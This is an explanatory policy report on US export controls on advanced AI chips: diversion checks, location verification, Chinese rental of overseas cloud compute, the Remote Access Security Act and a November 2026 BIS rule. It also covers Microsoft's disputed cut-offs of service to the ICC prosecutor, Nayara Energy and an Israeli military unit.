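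Here the suppliers are the alleged victims. A seller's paperwork is therefore useful, even though a buyer's signed promise not to pass servers on doesn't prove that it will keep them. If the promise is false, Singapore can prosecute the buyer for fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. If the seller never asks for a promise, there may be no false statement to prosecute.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
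|---|---|---|
| Search of the company register | Official owners and officers | Who really gives the orders |
| Review of the buyer's accounts | Whether the buyer could afford the chips by itself | Whose money it is using |
| Signed statement about end use | What the buyer promised | Whether it will keep the promise |
| Site inspection | What was in the building that day | Where the chips go afterward |

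Before November 2026, US rules generally did not require Nvidia to collect a list of its customers' customers. Sellers did have to investigate warning signs. In May 2025, BIS suggested some for data centers, such as a buyer that couldn't show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered. Even a full customer list would not have settled the Megaspeed case, because a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad legally.

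### One officer for a region

BIS relies on sellers partly because it has few staff to carry out inspections. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. That officer also has to check goods other than chips. BIS needs the host government's consent to inspect a site, and the inspection of Megaspeed was voluntary.

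Congress gave BIS about $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 for licensing and enforcement across all controlled products. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter averaged about $53 million an hour, so the company took in as much as the agency's annual budget in less than five hours.

More money would help, but BIS would still start with less information than the sellers have. BIS asked Nvidia for sales records to find out what Megaspeed had bought. A larger staff could make such requests earlier, visit more sites, and check what companies report instead of accepting it.

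### Asking a chip where it is

Many proposals would have the chip designer verify where its chips are after the sale. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes one method. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. To prove its identity, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server times the exchange.

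Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip at most 300 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor can pass this test. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometers away, would need at least 13 milliseconds.

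Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply is a reason to repeat the test but doesn't prove diversion. The method is poor at distinguishing places on opposite sides of a border, since 30 kilometers adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key or if the chip never goes online. But BIS would have good reason to visit if a thousand chips stopped responding at once.

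The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Under the original text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. A license holder would have to tell BIS promptly if it learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The government would also study whether to require further security features. The act had not become law by early December 2026, when Congress was deciding which chip controls to include in the annual defense bill.

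In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The technical objection to a mandate is therefore weaker than when Cotton introduced the bill, at least for newer chips.

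Nvidia's main public objection was to built-in controls that someone else could operate. Its security chief compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that researchers found to be flawed. Nvidia also had to reassure Chinese officials who suspected its chips of containing hidden controls. The security argument is strong against a remote off switch, which a hacker could use to shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers, but weaker against a location check, which only has to report where a chip is. Still, the bill also proposed a study of further features, which gave Nvidia some reason to worry that more controls would follow.

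A mandate would also expose Nvidia to more liability. If a location check showed that a chip sold to a Malaysian company was in China, Nvidia could no longer say that it didn't know, and under the act it would have to report the problem. In the model of a doubtful order, location checks raise the chance of punishment, p, and make it harder for the seller to misjudge q.

A smuggler is unlikely to install voluntary tracking software, so a customer's refusal can help a seller identify prohibited buyers. Suppose 10 percent of a seller's customers are prohibited buyers and none of them agrees to install the software. If half of the lawful customers agree, a customer who refuses has an 18 percent chance of being prohibited (10 / 55). If 90 percent of the lawful customers agree, the chance rises to 53 percent (10 / 19). A voluntary scheme therefore works best when nearly all lawful customers join,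 which Nvidia could encourage by offering participants discounts, warranties or early deliveries. The lawful customers who still refused, perhaps for privacy reasons, would then have trouble buying chips.

Under either scheme, someone has to follow up on the alarms. If a million exported chips responded once a day and one in 10,000 responses was wrongly flagged, there would be 100 false alarms a day. Nvidia could dismiss most of them by querying the chips again or by comparing chips in the same building, whereas BIS has one officer for the region. The government would depend on Nvidia, which sold the chips, to judge which alarms were serious.

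Location checks don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data center while every chip stays where the seller said it would be.

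## Chips rented through the cloud

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could lawfully rent them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 more. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

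### Why renting was not exporting

When a customer in Shanghai uses a chip in Jakarta, the chip stays in Jakarta and the customer brings the results to China. BIS reasoned similarly in January 2009, when it advised that a company offering computing power over a network was not exporting anything. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes the central passage: "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'". If a customer used the machines to produce controlled data and then sent the data abroad, the customer was responsible.

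In 2014 BIS said much the same about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes this as reaffirming the 2009 opinion. Both opinions addressed particular facts and suited the businesses of the time. Without them, a company selling accounting software online might have had to treat every foreign login as a possible export.

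The 2022 controls on AI chips restricted where the chips could be shipped, and BIS left its earlier opinions on cloud computing in place. Someone in Shanghai could therefore still legally use an H100 through the cloud, even though the chip could not be exported there.

BIS could have limited rental abroad by attaching conditions to export licenses for the chips, but it rarely did. One exception was the license for Microsoft's data center in the UAE. BIS had even less power over data centers in the United States, because an American cloud company that buys chips for a data center in Virginia exports nothing. Tan suspects that Chinese companies still preferred to rent outside the United States, since the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

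### A duty to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal carried out an order against foreign hackers that Trump signed in January 2021 and an order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, find out who ultimately owned the account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

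Ordinary Chinese customers could still have rented chips under this rule, but cloud companies and their trade groups objected to it. They argued that hackers would sign up with stolen identities, that the checks could conflict with foreign privacy laws, and that honest customers would move to providers outside the United States. The last argument had some merit, because the proposal covered American providers and their resellers but not independent foreign companies such as Megaspeed.

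Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. As a result, nobody in government has a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that getting this count is reason enough for Washington to adopt a know-your-customer scheme, even if the scheme never stops a customer.

### The Remote Access Security Act

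Congress has tried to give BIS direct authority over chip rental. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor a companion bill, which went to the Senate Banking Committee.

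The Senate had not voted on the act by July 30, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) named the annual defense bill as one possible way to pass it. The act had not become law by early December.

The act would not restrict any customer by itself. It would add remote access to the activities for which BIS can require a license, and BIS would then have to write regulations saying which chips, customers and uses need one. The two chambers' texts give the agency different amounts of room:

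| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or subject to their jurisdiction |
| Access to what | Anything that US export rules cover | Items on BIS's list of controlled items |
| Through what | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Main limit | The commerce secretary must find a possible serious risk to security or foreign policy | Names uses such as training AI models that could help make weapons of mass destruction |

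The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, thinks the Senate text is too narrow. According to its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the text would cover a company that rents bare machines to train a model but not one that trains the same model on a platform the cloud company manages. IAPS would add such platforms to the bill.

The House text may go much further and cover finished software, which would let BIS control who uses an AI model over the internet. The government already tried something similar in 2026, when the commerce secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic responded by shutting off access. IAPS says it is unclear whether existing law covers a person who uses a model without receiving its weights.

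### Oracle's case against the bill

Oracle, which had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it, became the most outspoken opponent of this bill. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, set out the company's case in June 2026 in *How we win* (Glueck, 2026). He begins by claiming that AI is mostly a commodity. He says anyone can buy the servers, memory and networking equipment, and the American lead in chips and models is a matter of months. Export controls work when buyers have no alternative, he argues, but Huawei and DeepSeek already offer one.

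Glueck concludes that the country that builds the most infrastructure first will win, even if its technology is only slightly better or slightly worse. Banks, hospitals and governments are choosing their platforms now and will find it hard to switch later. He compares this to 5G telephone networks, where Huawei won customers with low prices and state financing. Governments that later wanted to remove Huawei's equipment found it extremely expensive to do so. If American companies lose foreign customers, they will also have less money to spend on data centers, and their competitors will build more.

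His objections to the bill itself are mostly about its breadth:

- It would shut American companies out of 30 to 45 percent of the world market.
- It mentions neither chips nor amounts of computing power, so it would prohibit even harmless cloud services.
- It would bar every Chinese customer, along with any other customer that employs a Chinese national, even in Britain or Germany.
- It would forbid serving a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore while allowing the same service in Shenzhen or in Ashburn, Virginia.

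Glueck would keep controls on foreign militaries, intelligence services, sanctioned companies and smuggling networks, and stop there.

Much of this overstates what the bill would do. It authorizes BIS to write restrictions but does not require it to ban harmless services. The Senate text does name AI models among its examples of dangerous uses. But the House text grants very broad power, and a company choosing where to build for the next decade cannot count on BIS to use it sparingly.

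The claim about Chinese employees also has some basis. The Senate text covers people subject to Chinese jurisdiction, which could include a Chinese citizen working in Munich. But BIS would still have to decide to restrict that person's access, and even then the rest of the German company could keep using the service.

Glueck does not explain how he arrived at 30 to 45 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the available estimates for AI chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese rentals account for around 670,000 of the roughly nine million H100-equivalents that cloud companies could rent out, or about 7 percent. Glueck may have included ordinary cloud services, future growth and every company with a Chinese employee.

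The comparison with 5G is also weaker than it looks, because Huawei could make as much telephone equipment as the world would buy but can't yet make enough AI chips for China. Tan takes seriously the risk of driving customers toward Chinese technology, but concedes that Chinese suppliers have very few chips to spare for export. The argument will be stronger if they can export more, because a data center that commits to a supplier today may stay with it into the 2030s.

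Glueck's claim that the American lead is only a few months can also support the other side, because a small lead is easier to lose and a large amount of rented computing power could matter more. If American companies must not train the Chinese military's models, his narrower controls also leave a large gap. In their February 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and three allies cite a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. Few of them would appear on a list of sanctioned firms.

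ARI notes that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, gained access to banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers even though the United States had sanctioned it over human rights abuses.

Oracle also has money at stake, since it reportedly rents a great deal of computing power in Malaysia to ByteDance. That is a reason to check its numbers, especially the 30 to 45 percent figure.

Some better arguments for caution do not depend on Oracle's market share. Tan points out that the United States can cut off rental only once, and that China might respond with new limits on rare earths, as it did when Washington extended its controls to Chinese subsidiaries in 2025. American intelligence agencies may also learn something from Chinese customers of American clouds and would lose that source if those customers left, though nobody outside the agencies can say how valuable it is.

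### How much does rental add?

IAPS says that rental could increase China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. The figure comes from King, who set a lower and an upper limit. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted those owned by companies without a cloud business, those in China and those used by the leading American AI developers. About nine million remained, but they also serve banks, universities and other customers, so the number rented to China must be far lower. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from press reports of particular deals.

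If 670,000 is 60 percent of what China already has, then China has about 1.1 million chips (670,000 / 0.6). That total seems to leave out most smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates those at 660,000, with a wide margin of error, and its figures imply that China made or legally bought about 1.2 million more.

ChinaTalk separately puts China's total at about 2.7 million, including rented chips. King reports that ChinaTalk's analysts estimate the rented part at about one million.

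| Source of the estimate | Chips in China | Rented chips | Increase from rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1.1 million | 670,000 | 60% |
| Epoch AI for chips in China, King for rentals | 1.9 million | 670,000 | about 35% |
| ChinaTalk | 1.7 million | 1 million | about 60% |

The evidence therefore doesn't support a figure as firm as "at least 60 percent." King's lower figure may also include deals for data centers that were not yet running. But even 35 percent would be a large addition, and rented Blackwell chips are better for training than almost anything a Chinese company can legally own. Renting, which was legal, may have added about as much to China's computing power as smuggling did.

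### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted rental without waiting for Congress by placing a condition on chip exports. Since November 19, 2026, a seller has needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the seller knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

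The rule also covers chips that have already left the seller. If a Malaysian data center starts serving Chinese customers a year after it opens, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

Renting out a chip is therefore still not an export. Moving a chip or changing its purpose in order to rent it to the wrong customer requires a license. This approach let BIS keep most of its 2009 and 2014 opinions, but it left out data centers in the United States, where the chips never cross a border.

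The second part of the rule requires a license for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add others. If the seller reports the shipments, companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this part, but not from the limits on Chinese customers. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

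| Data center | Customer | License needed for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American company's, in Malaysia | A German carmaker | No, but the seller must report |
| American company's, in Malaysia | ByteDance, for a large AI model | Yes |
| Malaysian company's, in Malaysia | A Malaysian bank | Yes |
| Japanese company's, in Japan | Tencent, for a large AI model | Yes |
| American company's, in Virginia | ByteDance, for a large AI model | No |

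Glueck's complaint about Singapore and Virginia applies more to this rule than to the bill he was attacking, which Tan reads as covering American data centers too. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States.

BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule came out a week after Jensen Huang resigned, but lawyers had expected some of its provisions for months.

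### How many chips is 12 million?

The rule applies above 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 757.6.

A data center can rent Chinese customers 757 H100s without a license, and the 758th takes it over the limit. For newer chips, the calculation uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. These are the figures from Nvidia's published speeds, leaving out a shortcut called sparsity that doubles some of the advertised numbers:

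| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 16 | 15,840 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so two racks stay under the limit and a third exceeds it. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, two racks exceed it. Because BIS set a fixed limit in TPP, it will allow fewer chips as they get faster.

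The limit is far below the size of the deals that worried Congress. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips come to at least 83 million TPP, seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 come to 540 million. A Chinese company renting within the limit also could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. At full theoretical speed, 757 H100s would need five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Chips usually run at less than half that speed during training, so it would take closer to a year. The company could still adapt an existing model or run a finished one for a modest number of users.

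The easiest way around such a limit is to rent a little computing power from each of many data centers. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as one system. If two linked sites each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers, their combined total exceeds the limit. Unconnected sites renting the same amounts would be counted separately and stay under it.

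This makes sense for training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and slow connections between sites are a serious handicap. It works less well for running finished models, because a company could answer users' questions from ten unconnected data centers with 757 H100s each, and no single operator would see the total. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

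### What a data center now has to know

The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator has to check more than the customer named in its contract. Suppose a cloud company in Thailand rents 1,000 B200s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 400 of them to a start-up whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Those 400 chips total 14.4 million TPP. The Thai company needs to know who the reseller's customers are and who owns them, and so does Nvidia if it is supplying the chips for this purpose.

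Nvidia now has a strong reason to ask a cloud company for a list of its customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance in the rule, chip exporters and data centers must check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in embargoed countries. In the model of a doubtful order, q now includes the chance that an honest buyer will rent to the wrong customer.

The seller is responsible for what it knows at the time of sale. If the buyer's customers change later, the duty falls mainly on the operator, which may be a small company in a country where BIS has one officer. BIS could put that operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed four days after the rule took effect. That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every few years, but less so for one that plans to earn what it can from a single generation and then close.

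Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this milder threat because an operator that keeps serving an existing customer neither moves chips nor changes how they are used. Even so, an operator with a seven-year contract and no license has to either break the contract with its main customer or risk losing its supplier.

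An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, makes the checks harder. BIS considers these systems harmless. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs some of the world's largest and also develops language models, which can run on the same chips. Cloud companies generally can't see a customer's code, so they may have little besides ByteDance's own statements to show which kind of system it is running.

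### Who gains from the American exclusion

A Singaporean cloud company that wants to expand in its own city now needs a license for every shipment of advanced chips, even if all its customers are local banks. Amazon can expand there without these licenses, which saves it weeks or months and lets it promise customers a delivery date that its rival can't.

Tan puts American hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, so the advantage applies to a business that is already large. It also covers more companies than the UAE list of July 2026, because any company with an American headquarters qualifies, including CoreWeave, which is not on that list.

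The effect on Oracle is mixed. It can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but it needs a license to put new chips there for ByteDance. Nvidia has more to lose, because hyperscalers may replace smaller Asian cloud companies, which buy nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia.

The exclusion leaves BIS with fewer companies to worry about, all of which it can fine in the United States. But having an American headquarters is weak evidence that a company checks its customers carefully. Supermicro is American, and prosecutors say people inside it helped send servers to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given companies similar freedom if they met detailed security standards, whereas the stated condition here is a report on where the chips went.

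The exclusion could also hurt the policy, because BIS needs the consent of the five countries' governments to inspect sites. These governments have spent years attracting data centers, and American companies can now get chips more easily than their own companies can. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls. This warning may win some cooperation, but it will also make Chinese chips more attractive once there are enough of them.

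### Were the earlier deployments legal?

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about past data center projects "significant but contestable". BIS presents its new control as a logical extension of an existing one, which requires a license to supply chips "for" companies headquartered in an embargoed country. How far that requirement reaches depends on how broadly one reads "for". A Malaysian data center that rents 50 chips to ByteDance and serves hundreds of other customers did not obviously buy those chips for ByteDance. BIS has a better argument if the data center was built to ByteDance's order and has no other tenant.

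The White House had blurred the same distinction in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of breaking export rules. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, Kratsios said that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed" such chips in Thailand. Acquiring the chips without a license would have been illegal, but using someone else's was generally lawful at the time. Stan reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. The government has not published its evidence.

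A broad reading would expose many companies to penalties, because BIS usually has five years to bring a case. It could also affect chips running today, since US export rules forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. But companies could point to 17 years in which BIS said that renting was not exporting. The lawyer Scott Wise notes that cloud providers built their compliance systems on that understanding. BIS would have a stronger case where a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled the building, because the cloud company may have been little more than the nominal buyer.

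### Moonshot and other Chinese developers

In early November, shortly before the rule, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot wanted to rent chips from smaller cloud companies in Europe. Days after BIS announced the rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

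Tencent's deal in Japan works out to $80,000 per chip. At that price, Moonshot would have got about 1,900 chips, more than five times the limit. Chinese customers can no longer easily use Europe instead, because the limits on them apply there too.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the curbs may delay new models from two Beijing developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but now expects the interval to double, which could delay its next one, Kimi K4, until mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not finish it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

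These delays fit the view that rented chips mattered a great deal to Chinese developers, but the rule is probably not the only cause. It took effect on November 19, when a model due that month would normally have been nearly finished. American developers were also making it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using on a large scale. The forecasts also come from unnamed people at companies that were still looking for other chips, and K4 could arrive sooner if Moonshot finds them.

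Chinese companies responded within days because they had contracts to sign or drop. Cloud companies and chip sellers have until January 19, 2027, to comment to BIS, and Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the 12 million limit and how linked sites are added together. Their comments on linked sites will matter most to the large operators, whose data centers are nearly all connected.

The United States is now the largest remaining lawful source of chips for a Chinese developer that needs thousands at once. American cloud companies may rent it chips located there, at least until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act and BIS writes rules under it. They may also refuse, and no public rule governs that decision.

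## Microsoft and disputed cut-offs of service

American cloud companies also cut off customers whom no export rule covers. In 2025 Microsoft faced three disputes over such cut-offs, involving a prosecutor in The Hague, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit. These customers mostly lost email, office software and storage rather than access to large numbers of AI chips. But Microsoft controls access to all of these in the same way, because it can disable an account on machines it owns.

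People often confuse three reasons for a cut-off. A government may have ordered it, which leaves the company little choice. The company may have dropped the customer to be safe after an unclear order, which is over-compliance. Or the company may be enforcing its own terms of service without any government request. The government should be held responsible for a clear order and the company for enforcing its own terms, but when an order is unclear, each can blame the other.

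### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to people under these sanctions. In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that, according to court staff, Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

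Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended services to the court. The reply is consistent with the report, since Khan could have lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs, but it doesn't identify who disabled his account.

In February 2026, British members of Parliament put that question to Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said the decision was the court's and compared it to Parliament's IT department deciding who has an email account. Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company returned to its 2025 wording but,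 Briefly adds, still maintains that the court made the decisions about user access. Nobody has said publicly what Microsoft would have done if the court had refused.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a company obeying a binding order. There was some doubt about whether the order applied, because Microsoft's customer was the court, which was not yet under sanctions itself. But a company has almost no reason to risk a fine over one email account. In 2025 the maximum civil fine under the main US sanctions law was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. If Microsoft made $100 a year on the account, the expected fine would exceed a year's profit once the chance of paying $377,700 passed about one in 3,800.

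Microsoft could have asked the US Treasury for a license to keep serving Khan, but there is no public sign that it did. The court had weeks or months of warning. Khan could appeal to the Treasury, which can take people off the sanctions list, or to American courts.

The United States later sanctioned several judges of the International Criminal Court. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how one of them, Kimberly Prost of Canada, lost her Amazon account, her credit card and her Microsoft-hosted email. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. The Russian trade publication CNews reported in *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026)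 that by September 2026 the court had decided to give up every system supplied by a company under US jurisdiction.

*US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole and gave it a six-month ultimatum. The sanctions could have cut the court off from all American software. But the same day, the Treasury issued a license with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. Two weeks before the sanctions, a defense lawyer at the court had said that Microsoft was ending its cooperation with the court, according to *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (Azernews, 2026). Neither Microsoft nor the court appears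 to have confirmed this.

CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September because it feared American sanctions. The United States had not yet sanctioned the court itself, and ProcoliX is not an American company. This looks like over-compliance, and it means the court could not escape American pressure just by choosing a Dutch supplier.

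### Nayara Energy

On July 18, 2025, the European Union added Nayara Energy to its sanctions against Russia. Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of it. Within ten days Microsoft had cut off the company's email, its Teams accounts and its access to its own data. Nayara said it had paid for its licenses in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Dhanam's *Microsoft relents after Nayara Energy moves court over service block* adds that Nayara said it had received no notice and that the cut-off had no basis in Indian or American law.

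Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and sued Microsoft. Microsoft restored Nayara's services just before the hearing on July 30, according to The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025).

EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done wholly or partly there. They don't automatically apply to an American company serving an Indian one in India. Microsoft has subsidiaries and data centers in Europe, so the sanctions may have covered some of its service to Nayara, an Indian refiner, but Microsoft did not publish its reasoning for the suspension. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

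Microsoft then restored the services while still in talks with the EU about whether they could continue, which suggests that the sanctions did not clearly require a cut-off. A company that thought the law left it no choice would probably have waited for the talks to finish, unless officials had already reassured it in private. Over-compliance is therefore the best explanation for the cut-off.

The Delhi High Court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off Nayara's services. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* states that the court recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and left Nayara free to return to court. The lawsuit got Nayara its email back within days but set no precedent. The sanctions hurt Nayara more in other ways, since it had to cut production because shipowners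 wanted to end their contracts and it ran short of fuel storage, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

### The Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On September 25 its president told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft acted without a government order, relying on its standard terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

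The reviewers studied Microsoft's own accounts, documents and emails rather than the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This fits Heim and colleagues' finding that cloud companies know how much customers use their services but not what for. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A ban on mass surveillance is hard to enforce if the company learns of violations only through the press.

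Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. It describes no appeal to anyone outside Microsoft. Microsoft wrote the rule, hired the investigators and made the decision, whereas two governments had helped negotiate the promises it enforced in its agreement with G42.

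The cut-off was also narrow, since the ministry kept its other Microsoft software and cloud services. According to press reports, it planned to move the data to a rival cloud. If it did, the decision ended Microsoft's involvement in the surveillance but did not stop the surveillance. Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously.

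### Who can challenge the company?

| | Khan's account | Nayara | Israeli unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Disputed | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Ground | US sanctions on Khan | Microsoft's reading of EU sanctions | Microsoft's terms of service |
| Notice | Talks with the court from February 2025 | None, according to Nayara | A public review, about six weeks before |
| Where to appeal | US Treasury, US courts | Delhi High Court | Microsoft, or a claim under the contract |
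| What the customer could do instead | Use Proton Mail | Use Rediff until Microsoft relented | Move to a rival cloud |

Critics say companies like Microsoft govern without being accountable to anyone. Nayara called Microsoft's decision to cut off its service "corporate overreach". The criticism is strongest when the public can't find out why service was cut off, and Microsoft explained its reasons in detail only in the Israeli case.

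That case also drew the opposite criticism, that Microsoft had done too little. BHRRC's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability* describes warnings about the company's remaining Israeli military contracts. It also reports that the board asked investors to reject a shareholder proposal on the company's human rights checks. The Palestinians whose calls the unit allegedly recorded had even less influence, because they were not Microsoft's customers and so had no contract to enforce.

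Courts and contracts give customers only partial protection against being cut off by Microsoft. Nayara's lawsuit worked quickly, but Nayara is a large company whose home courts have power over Microsoft. A small business would struggle to pay for a lawsuit, and an international court would find it awkward to sue a supplier for obeying American law. Cloud contracts also usually let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the terms or exposes the provider to legal risk, so a customer who sues may still lose.

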